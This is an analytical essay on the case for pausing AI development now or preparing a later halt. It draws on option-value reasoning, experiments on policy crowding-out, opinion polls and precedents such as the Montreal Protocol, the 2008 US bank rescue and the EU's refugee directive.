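*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea owes much to two papers on irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered the choice between developing land and preserving it. They concluded that people who expect to learn more later should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than a comparison of average benefits would suggest, even if they do not mind risk. Claude Henry (1974) reached much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

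Suppose a dam would be worth 12. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and the owner will find out which next year. The valley is worth 10 on average, so an owner who had to make a final decision today would build the dam. An owner who can wait will keep the valley if it is worth 20 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, for an average value of 16. The option value is the difference, 4, so the owner should wait unless the loss from a year without the dam is greater than that.

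A pause in AI development might keep options open that continued development would close. Extinction would be irreversible, and less dramatic steps might be hard to reverse as well. Scher and colleagues point out that once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train next, which takes more intrusive measures. Chips also continue to spread, and governments that come to see the military importance of AI may build secret facilities. An effective pause could therefore become impossible while people wait to see whether they need one.

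Opponents of a pause can argue that the pause itself would be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment as well as on slow improvements in hardware. A pause would frighten investors and probably become an "AI winter", a long period without funding that would be hard to recover from. wolajacy also considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

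Katja Grace thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. Carlsmith agrees with wolajacy that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, but he thinks any restraint would be too leaky to last that long. The secret projects that make a long pause hard to enforce also make a permanent one unlikely. A pause could still have lasting effects that restarting AI development would not undo, such as a lost lead or emergency powers that a government never gives up.

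Both sides can therefore claim option value. Option value doesn't settle whether to pause, but it helps explain what waiting requires. The owner of the valley learns something useful by waiting, and can still build the dam or leave the valley alone. Governments that wait to see whether AI becomes dangerous need to find out in time and then be able to stop it, and at the moment they could not be confident of doing either.

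### How good the machinery has to be

Another invented example shows roughly how reliable a later halt would need to be. Suppose pausing now causes a loss of 10 and removes the danger. If nobody pauses now, there is a probability of 0.2 that AI will turn out to be dangerous, in which case it will cause a loss of 100 unless governments halt it in time. The later halt also causes a loss of 10 and succeeds with probability *q*.

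If AI is dangerous, the average loss from waiting is 10*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 90*q*, where *q* is the probability that a later halt succeeds. The probability that AI is dangerous is only 0.2, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (100 − 90*q*), which is 20 if a later halt always fails and 2 if it always succeeds. Pausing now has an expected loss of 10, so waiting is better if *q* is greater than five ninths, or about 0.56.

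A success rate of 56 percent is harder to reach than it may sound, because *q* covers much more than engineering. The machinery has to be ready, somebody has to recognise the danger in time, leaders have to order the halt, and the halt has to hold. If each step had an 85 percent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only 52 percent of the time, and pausing now would be better.

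The delay argument is about whether leaders would order a halt. If preparing made them less willing to, better monitoring might not raise *q*. For example, preparation might raise the chance that a halt would hold from 50 to 90 percent but cut the chance that leaders would order one from 80 to 40 percent. The product of the two would fall from 40 to 36 percent.

The example leaves out a great deal, and some of the omissions change the answer considerably.

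| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| The probability of danger is 0.1 | 0 |
| The probability of danger is 0.5 | 0.89 |
| A later halt costs 30 | 0.71 |
| Governments also halt AI in a quarter of the cases where it is safe | 0.67 |
| A pause now prevents the loss only 80 percent of the time, with no second attempt | 0.33 |

The decision to pause now or wait depends most on how dangerous one thinks AI is. People who put the danger at one in ten should wait even if a later halt would probably fail, while those who put it at one in two should wait only if a later halt would almost certainly work. Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about the size of the danger. Someone who expects great benefits from AI would also see a pause as a greater loss. If the loss from pausing now were more than 20, waiting would be better even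 with no chance of a later halt.

The dispute over preparation depends most on whether an early pause would be reliable. A pause now would need an inventory, inspectors and an agreement as much as a later one would. If an improvised pause prevented the loss only half the time, the total expected harm would be 20, no less than from waiting with no chance of a later halt. Better machinery for a pause would reduce the expected harm both of pausing now and of waiting, so improved monitoring is not necessarily a reason to delay.

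The sums also leave out the cost of preparing, anything people learn while they wait, and the possibility that a pause now would help governments build the machinery. They treat the danger as a single event with a known probability, but nobody knows the probability, and there might be several dangerous moments.

### An early pause or a late one

Many people who expect to want a pause eventually do not want one yet, partly because waiting would give researchers more capable models to study. In 2023, when the proposal was to stop at the level of GPT-4, supporters of a conditional pause argued that this would greatly benefit alignment research. More capable AI could also do some of the research itself. Carlsmith thinks this is very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and he wants any restraint to leave room for it.

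Another reason to prepare first is that governments may tolerate only a few months of pause in total. If so, they should save those months for when AI is improving fastest. Evidence of danger will probably accumulate, so a later pause might win more support and last longer. A conditional pause may also attract the wider coalition that Karnofsky hoped for, since it does not ask companies to give up anything they are already doing.

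Supporters of a later pause also fear a backlash. If governments stopped AI at great expense and no danger became apparent, the public might turn against safety measures in general. Carlsmith shares some of this concern, and warns that badly judged or badly executed restraint could polarise people without making anyone safer. He also mentions the danger of an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a pause and then reaches society all at once, before people have adapted to it. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht considers it fortunate that there is little overhang in computing power today. AI developers have made their breakthroughs about as soon as the available hardware allowed, so hardware has limited the speed of progress. He takes this as a reason to be wary of dramatic action.

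Saving a pause for the last possible moment is risky because nobody can stop AI development instantly. Governments must agree, write orders and check that companies obey them, and the companies may be getting closer to danger in the meantime. People also may not recognise the last moment when it comes. Scher and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, and conclude that governments should set conservative limits. If governments wait until everyone is confident that the models are dangerous, a first pause may come too late.

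Supporters of an early pause also disagree about political willingness, which they think grows with use. They argue that a government that had paused AI once would have the staff, legal precedents and experience to do it again, and that voters who had seen it happen would no longer believe technological progress is unstoppable. Grace doubts that involving the public is as dangerous as some people around her think. Nobody has paused frontier AI across the industry, so there is no direct evidence about whether a first pause would use up political support or build it. The answer probably depends on how the first pause goes, and an improvised one is more likely to go badly.

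Grace's argument that too little regulation does far more harm than too much also applies to timing, since pausing too early is a form of too much regulation. Carlsmith offers a way to check it. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent annual chance that something other than AI, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, will destroy humanity's future. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, people who care mainly about the survival of civilisation should find another year of delay worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. For people who care only about those alive today, the reduction would have to be at least 1 percentage point.

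Carlsmith thinks researchers could quite easily achieve this for several years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument he discusses, considers only the interests of people alive today and favours a delay of a few years at most. Grace's comparison is therefore persuasive for the first years of a pause and weaker for a very long one. All these calculations assume that the pause works and ends when it should, but a real pause could have the political drawbacks that worry Carlsmith.

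Some people who favour waiting accept part of the case for an early pause. They agree that having the machinery for a pause would make later pauses easier, because it would shorten the time between a decision and a halt, but they point out that this is mostly true even if governments do not pause now. They also think the main obstacle is that few people believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, rather than that people think a pause is impossible. If so, pausing now to prove that it can be done would achieve less than its supporters hope. Someone can expect the best time for a pause to be more than a year away and still think plans for verifying one are urgent.

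Governance systems that nobody has used might still fail when governments need them. A rehearsal could provide some of the experience of an early pause with much less disruption. For example, governments could order a few monitored data centres to stop training for a week, then test whether inspectors could identify which ones had stopped without being told.

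## Do modest measures weaken support for stronger ones?

The delay argument depends largely on the premise that modest measures reduce demand for stronger ones. Social scientists have tested similar ideas in other fields, mostly environmental policy. They typically tell a random subset of participants about a modest measure, then compare that group's support for a stronger one with the other participants' support. Some of these experiments found *crowding out*, a loss of support for a strong measure because a weaker one is on offer or in place. Others found no effect or increased support.

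### Companies that regulate themselves

The research most like the 2023 dispute over AI companies' safety policies is about pollution. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict environmental laws by voluntarily adopting modest rules of their own. They ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation, respond to these voluntary programmes.

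Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The result for activists and officials matters most, because activists would have to campaign for a pause and officials would have to draft it. The experiments make it more plausible that AI companies' safety policies reduce support for a moratorium, as Leahy and Gabe complained.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. This complicates the case for having all the leading AI companies adopt the same safety policy. An industry-wide policy does more good than one that covers a single company, but it may also make people more likely to think that nothing else is necessary.

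However, it is sometimes reasonable for people to want less regulation. If a voluntary programme cuts pollution, there is less reason to pass a law. The experiments also measured what people wanted, not whether legislatures acted later than they otherwise would have.

In two other studies, researchers found that support for a law can rise when a company announces that it has already adopted the practice the law would require, such as selling cage-free eggs, although the effect depended on people's politics. This may not conflict with what Malhotra and colleagues found, because a law that requires what companies already do looks reasonable and cheap, whereas a much stricter law looks less necessary than before. If AI follows the same pattern, voluntary testing of models would make compulsory testing more likely and a pause less likely.

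Self-regulation could also cause delay without reassuring anyone. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a mathematical model of regulators, companies and the activists who boycott them. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A regulator might plausibly wait if companies may soon do part of the job at their own expense.

### A nudge and a tax

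The most detailed evidence of crowding out comes from six experiments that three behavioural scientists published in 2019. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The modest one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. Electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments, everyone decided on each policy separately, but some considered the tax first and others the nudge first.

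| Participants in the comparison | Support for the tax alone or first (%) | Support for the tax with the nudge available or first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70 | 55 |
| 401 people online | 72 | 63 |
| 399 people online, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46 | 38 |
| 402 people online, with the tax's costs spelled out | 45 | 26 |
| 409 people online, in a different order | 61 | 43 |
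| 321 graduates of a public policy school, in a different order | 76 | 59 |
| 379 people online, in a different order | 70 | 60 |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Three of the differences could be chance if taken alone, but all seven are unlikely to point the same way by chance. People could support the tax without giving up the nudge, so the drop was not simply the result of a forced choice.

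The researchers also checked whether people merely dislike adopting two policies at once. When they replaced the energy nudge with one that enrolled workers in a pension plan, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent, so a nudge reduced support only when it addressed the same problem as the tax. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

Expertise did not prevent crowding out. More than half of the policy graduates said they had held a job that influenced public policy, and the effect also appeared among them. This again suggests that the people who write laws are susceptible to it.

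Most participants thought the nudge would be about as effective as the tax or more effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, the researchers told some people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Among them, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of people who considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed (79 percent, compared with 82). Telling people that the government could use the carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes similarly raised support for the tax, to 73 percent.

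This suggests that campaigners who want both monitoring and a pause can back a modest measure and say plainly how little it does, without losing support for it. Lord Browne told people about the limits of a modest measure when he criticised Britain's AI Security Institute.

But the experiments lasted about five minutes, and the online participants were paid 50 cents to make hypothetical decisions. In a real dispute, people would spend months hearing lobbyists argue that the nudge was enough and campaigners argue that it wasn't. The participants heard neither, and it is hard to guess which side would be more persuasive.

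### Saving energy in Japan

People may also ask less of their government when they think about what they have done themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a campaign urged Japanese households to save electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people in Japan and published the results in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017).

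Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes a study in which half the participants ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during a campaign. The others either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it. Those who filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also gave energy and the environment a lower priority as national issues.

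Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel enough progress had been made. He later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that those who ticked the most boxes turned most sharply against government action. A checklist with a single easy step had no clear effect. Werfel also tested whether people opposed the tax because they felt morally good about themselves, but the results were inconclusive.

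The checklist reminded people of their past efforts but didn't cause them, so the experiment can't show that saving electricity makes anyone oppose a tax. It also concerned sacrifices people had made themselves, whereas hardly any voter has made a sacrifice to keep AI safe, and reading about a chip register doesn't make anyone feel they have done their share. The result applies better to AI if Werfel is right about progress, because people can believe a problem is being dealt with no matter who is doing it.

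An experiment in New Zealand found a similar effect. Before surveying 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks" (small rural properties), researchers told some of them how important individual action was for the climate. Landcare Research reports that this message reduced support for national climate policy, and was more likely to do so than to reduce support for biodiversity policy. The resulting paper, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), notes that this matters because national policy can often cut emissions much more than household measures can.

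### Evidence against crowding out

On the whole, crowding out doesn't show up when researchers pool many experiments, as it should if it were a general law. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of whether getting people to do one green thing affects what else they do or support. The average effect on support for policy was −0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. (Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, and the pooled effect in the nudge experiments was 0.3.) People became slightly more likely to say they intended to do other green things.

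Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021) updated this work in *More green than gray?*, with 38 studies of 26,613 people. They again found little or no effect on other green behaviour, though they looked at intentions and behaviour, not support for policy. They explain that an intervention can have no overall effect because some people want to be consistent and so do more, while others feel they have done enough.

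These averages are evidence against the idea that any small step weakens support for large ones. They are weaker evidence against the findings of Malhotra and colleagues and the nudge experiments, because people in those studies heard about a competing solution to the same problem, and recycling a bottle does not compete with a carbon tax in that way.

*Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and sometimes increases it. One condition for a reduction was that the policy appeared to cost individuals rather than industry. A pause in AI would at first appear to cost a few very large companies, so modest measures should be less likely to weaken support for it. That could change if voters came to see a pause as a threat to their pensions or to new medicines.

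Research on solar geoengineering is more relevant to AI than research on recycling. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, without removing greenhouse gases. Critics have long worried that people who heard about this fallback would see less need to cut emissions. Similarly, critics of preparation worry that people who hear about an AI off switch will see less need to use it soon.

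*Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans who received information about geoengineering were significantly more likely to support a national carbon tax. The few similar experiments have mostly had similar results. A much larger test, with about 340,000 people on Facebook, found little or no effect in either direction on support for an environmental charity's mission, except with extreme messengers or wording.

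One possible reason is that the proposal itself is alarming. People who learn that scientists are seriously considering dimming the sun may conclude that the climate is in worse trouble than they thought. The July 2026 letter may likewise have worried its readers more than it reassured them. But requesting a tool is different from having one, and none of the geoengineering experiments shows how people would react to a working fallback that already existed.

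### What Americans choose when offered milder rules

No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to test whether voluntary commitments, milder rules or monitoring tools change support for pausing or banning advanced AI. The best available substitute is a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on this poll.

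One option in the poll was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which amounts to a pause. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. The pattern was similar for data centres. A local ban was preferred by 57 percent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but by only 38 percent when the alternative was data centres whose AI had to meet safety and other requirements.

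The poll doesn't show that hearing about standards turns people against a pause, even though the result looks like crowding out on a huge scale. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban, without ever thinking less of the ban. The poll does show that many voters who would take a pause over nothing would prefer something else, and a politician who wants to avoid a pause can offer it to them.

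The wording also made the standards attractive. They would require guardrails to prevent AI from helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI will stay under human control, so voters were comparing a pause with standards that may be impossible to meet. The nudge experiments suggest that the gap would shrink if voters were told this. Someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake can still fairly welcome the result, since most voters seem to want AI made safe rather than stopped.

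Even so, 82 percent of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which, taken literally, is a conditional halt. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a poll offers no alternative, which probably explains part of the gap between 82 percent and 21 percent. Some voters may also dislike the word "ban" more than the policy.

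Voluntary measures did much worse. Only 22 percent preferred voluntary government review of the most capable models to required review, and 24 percent preferred company-led standards to government-led ones. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 American adults the same month, found that just 9 percent thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public. AI companies may struggle to reassure people who trust them so little, so the results of Malhotra and colleagues could overstate how voluntary promises affect public opinion on AI. Officials who work closely with the companies may be more trusting than the public, however.

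Other surveys address related questions but don't answer this one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people choose between hypothetical proposals that differed in purpose, in whether governments or technology firms developed them, and in whether they applied nationally or internationally. That design can show whose rules people prefer, but not whether existing rules reduce their support for a ban. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), neither a majority of AI researchers nor a majority of the American public supported banning or discouraging AI that has its own experiences, though both groups supported other precautions. People may therefore reject a ban for reasons unrelated to a milder alternative.

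### The missing experiment

It would not be hard to test the premise on AI directly. Researchers could give everyone the same short account of the risks and then randomly assign them to read about one of five things:

1. a new law on an unrelated subject;
2. safety commitments that every leading AI company has adopted voluntarily;
3. mandatory safety tests that the government already carries out;
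4. a chip register and inspectors that would let the government enforce a halt;
5. the same register and inspectors, with a sentence saying that they do not slow AI unless somebody orders a halt.

Everyone would then say how strongly they supported a pause, without choosing between it and anything else. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes questions that could be reused. In its survey, people rated statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" from 1 to 7. Separate statements covered bans on AI smarter than humans and on data centres large enough to train it. Researchers could also invite participants to write to their representative, since that takes more effort than ticking a box.

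If the delay argument is right, people who read about the register and inspectors should support a pause less than those who read about the unrelated law. If the extra sentence restored that support, adding it would be an easy remedy. If support rose with or without the extra sentence, preparation would be helping. The comparison with voluntary commitments and mandatory tests would show whether people respond differently to preparations for a halt than to measures meant to provide safety without one.

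To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in support from 50 to 45 percent, the survey would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 8,000 in total. Researchers should ask participants again a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within days would matter little. They should also repeat the experiment with legislators' staff and officials. With 300 of them in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, but that would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one found among the policy graduates.

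### Tools for a pause and substitutes for one

In the experiments that found crowding out, the modest measure usually seemed to solve part of the problem by itself. A renewable energy default cuts emissions even without a carbon tax, and so does a household that turns off its air conditioning. People who overestimate these effects can reasonably conclude that they need the tax less. Crowding out was also more likely when the strong measure was costly to the people asked about it, and less likely when they knew how little the modest one would do.

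A chip register, by contrast, makes no AI system safer until somebody uses it to enforce a rule, so a voter who understands that has no reason to feel that the danger has shrunk. The same goes for methods of checking whether a rival country has stopped training, and for the legal power to close a data centre. All three are closer to the equipment for collecting a carbon tax than to an alternative to the tax.

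Modest measures might even raise support for a pause. Some people oppose a pause because they think China would cheat, or that the halt would be chaotic and expensive. Good verification would partly address these objections, just as the promise to cut other taxes won people over to the carbon tax. No experiment has tested this for AI, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that a register would make people complacent.

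Other kinds of preparation look much more like substitutes for a pause. Government testing of new models may catch some dangerous ones, and company safety policies may prevent some accidents, so people can believe that these measures are enough. A programme that combines testing with monitoring could therefore weaken support for a pause because of the testing, even if the monitoring has no such effect, especially if ministers present the whole programme as the answer to AI risk.

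How governments and campaigners present preparation could matter a great deal. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends describing small measures as steps towards a larger goal. Supporters of a pause can easily do this with a chip register by saying it exists to make a halt enforceable, but many of the July signatories could not say this, because they do not agree that a halt is the goal.

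A working off switch for AI would be the hardest case. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent of voters wanted one for the most powerful systems. If a government had one, voters might worry less about AI and be more willing to let development continue. Their confidence would be justified if officials could recognise the danger in time and would then use the switch. Otherwise, it would be misplaced and would reduce the pressure on officials to act.

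## What earlier contingency plans and framework treaties led to

The delay argument's second premise is that governments often don't use what they have prepared, so frameworks fail to produce the action they were built for. Opinion experiments cannot test this premise, but history has examples on both sides. Governments followed one framework treaty with a near-total ban within a decade, and another with more than twenty years of talks. The European Union left a refugee law unused for two decades and then used it within days.

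### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, but governments could not agree on international limits. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research, monitoring and sharing information. The treaty did not limit CFCs, but governments agreed to keep negotiating and to aim for a binding protocol in 1987.

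Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The Vienna Convention took legal effect only a year after the Montreal signing, so the continuing talks and the target date probably helped more than the convention did.

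Governments soon went further, agreeing in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000. In 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had more time and a fund to help them pay. The CFC limits became stricter, whereas critics of flexible AI governance expect conditions to loosen when they are about to bind.

Governments took a similar approach to climate change, with much less success. Several European countries wanted the 1992 UN climate convention to include binding limits on greenhouse gases, but the United States refused, so the convention only set a non-binding aim for rich countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels, but it did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement,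 nearly every country has a target, but each country chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it. By 2015, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by more than half since 1992.

Scholars mostly attribute the difference to how the two problems differ and to the details of the protocols, not to the frameworks. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises that American officials thought the Montreal Protocol would be well worth its cost to the United States, but expected Kyoto to cost the country more than it gained. The economist Scott Barrett emphasises that the Montreal Protocol, unlike Kyoto, used trade to penalise countries that stayed out. Its members had to stop trading CFCs with those countries, which would then lose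 suppliers and customers.

CFC makers could also hope to sell substitutes. The prospect of substitutes encouraged governments to act, and the prospect of regulation encouraged companies to look for substitutes. DuPont stopped looking around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when they seemed likely. This supports the case for acting on AI before every practical problem has a solution, since companies may not look for solutions until they expect a limit.

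The Montreal Protocol was also easier to tighten than the climate convention. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already lists by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against it and needs no new ratification. They have always agreed without a vote, but a government that could lose one has less reason to hold out. The members of the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few reluctant governments can hold up the rest.

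Of the two frameworks, the climate convention is more likely to have delayed decisive action, because its annual conferences let governments look busy while emissions rose. But the US Senate would probably have rejected binding limits in 1992 even without the convention. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. The convention may have taken pressure off more willing governments, though nobody has a good way to measure that.

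Frontier AI resembles both problems in part. Few companies build the most capable models or the chips that train them, just as few companies made CFCs. But AI developers have no substitute to sell, and they and their governments expect enormous benefits from AI, so they would find a limit much harder to accept than a change of refrigerant.

### The American bank plan of 2008

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend in March 2008, US Treasury officials started planning for something worse. Two of them, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo that became known as "Break the Glass". Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls that it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. The memo listed four options for the government: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. The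 officials had in mind a $500 billion fund. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took the plan to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that April.

They did not ask Congress for the money because the economy was still growing and they saw no chance of getting it. *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, by three other officials (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), adds that they feared a refusal might cause the collapse they were trying to avoid. Swagel thought Congress would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could testify that the crisis had arrived, when it might be too late to prevent it.

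Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September. The Treasury's staff returned to the options in the memo, and on 20 September they sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, say the fall in share prices weakened some of the resistance to the bill. Congress passed an amended bill on 3 October.

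The Treasury then decided to buy stakes in banks instead of mortgage assets. Officials had learned that they could not run even small test auctions for the assets until about December, and the markets were still falling. The memo had included buying stakes as an option, but Paulson had disliked it because it resembled nationalisation. Officials wrote the terms in four days and presented them to the heads of the nine largest banks on 13 October. They could change course because, as Jester and colleagues explain, the law let the Treasury buy any financial instrument it judged necessary for stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve. Swagel believes Congress would have refused an open request to buy stakes in banks. The flexible wording therefore made a stronger measure possible, though the switch also made Congress more hostile to the rescue.

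It is hard to say how much time the memo saved. It gave officials options they had already debated, but they still needed legal authority and, once they had it, had to work out the details of the option they chose. Swagel also helped write the memo, and he admits readers will find his account defensive or self-serving.

A less famous preparation from the same year worked better. In July 2008 Paulson asked Congress for the power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the American mortgage market, and to let their regulator take control of them. He hoped these powers would calm investors and make a rescue unnecessary. Congress passed the law on 30 July. Bankers whom the Treasury hired to examine the companies' books then found both deeply insolvent, and the government took control on 7 September, 39 days after the law passed. Swagel recalls that nobody had expected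 to use the power so soon.

A government may ask for a power purely as a precaution and then use it within weeks. This is some comfort to people who fear that a government would never use an AI off switch, but it also gives opponents of a pause a reasonable cause for concern.

### A refugee law that waited twenty years

The EU adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. If very large numbers of people flee to Europe, national governments can use the directive to protect all of them without examining each case. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes this step, and ministers from the member states decide by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no single country has a veto.

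Nearly a million people, most of them Syrians, reached the Greek coast in 2015, according to the EU Migration Law Blog. The European Parliament had called for the directive's use, but governments did not use it, just as they had not used it after the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia and Libya. SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, attributes this to disagreement among member states. By 2020 the directive was on its way to being repealed, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

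Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 2 March the Commission proposed using the directive, and ministers agreed two days later. Riisnæs calls the negotiations remarkably efficient. The vote was unanimous, according to *Developments in Ukraine*, an account by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). About 650,000 people had already arrived, and ministers expected between 2.5 and 6.5 million.

The law did not change between 2015 and 2022, so it cannot explain the difference. The directive requires a "mass influx" but gives no number, which makes using it essentially a political decision (Trauner and Valodskaite, 2022). In *Why the Temporary Protection Directive was Activated*, Westlund and Chernenko (2026) think that earlier crises might have met the same condition, and they explain the difference mainly by Ukraine's close ties with the EU and the threat that Russia posed to Europe. Practical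 considerations also mattered. Ukraine borders the EU, so no country in between could hold people back, and Ukrainians could already enter without visas. Governments could not have kept them out by refusing to use the directive, and they would have had to process millions of individual asylum claims.

The case complicates the arguments of both sides in the AI dispute. For two decades the directive was a standard example of an unused framework, and it did not prompt governments to act in 2015. But there is no sign that it stopped them from acting, since that year they adopted a separate scheme to move asylum seekers from Greece and Italy to other countries, over the objections of four members. And if the EU had finished repealing the directive, ministers would have had to write a new law during a war.

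Temporary protection has also lasted a long time. In July 2026 EU ambassadors approved an extension to March 2028, as CNA's *EU extends right to stay for Ukrainians, excludes military-age men* (2026) reported. They also tightened the terms, as described in Euronews' *EU excludes military-age Ukrainian men from temporary protection* (2026). The measure has not outlived its purpose, because the war has continued, but anyone who doubts that a "temporary" pause in AI would end on schedule could still cite it.

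### Pandemic rankings

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, just before Covid-19, rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was about 40. The United States ranked first with 83.5, but then had one of the worst pandemics of any rich country.

Researchers soon found that the scores were a poor guide to how countries would fare. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports no correlation with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reaches a similar conclusion for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among the larger EU countries and Britain, deaths per person were at first higher in countries with higher scores. But Goldschmidt (2022), in *The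 Global Health Security Index*, found that this pattern had vanished by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021, so judging preparation by the first few months would have been wrong, or at least premature.

Comparing reported deaths is unfair to well-prepared countries, which tend to have older populations and to count deaths more carefully. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for this in 183 countries. They divided the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths (all deaths above the normal level) in 2020 and 2021 by the deaths expected if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at American rates. Countries with higher index scores did better on this measure, even after an adjustment for income. But the result disappeared when the researchers used excess-death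 estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Some of them also work for an organisation that helps to produce the index.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Across 59 countries, they found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly faded when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. The index may largely reflect rich countries' better institutions. Ledesma and colleagues' figures suggest something similar, since a country's results correlated much more closely with its government's effectiveness (−0.60) than with its record of practising its plans (−0.12, which could be chance).

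Britain had held pandemic exercises but was still unprepared for Covid-19. In 2019 people at home and abroad widely believed that it was among the best-prepared countries in the world, but its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's official inquiry, Hallett (2024) found that officials "virtually abandoned" the strategy when they first faced Covid-19. They had paid too little attention to preventing a pandemic, had no testing and tracing system that they could expand, and had learned too little from earlier exercises. In a statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), she added that the government had never properly tested the strategy.

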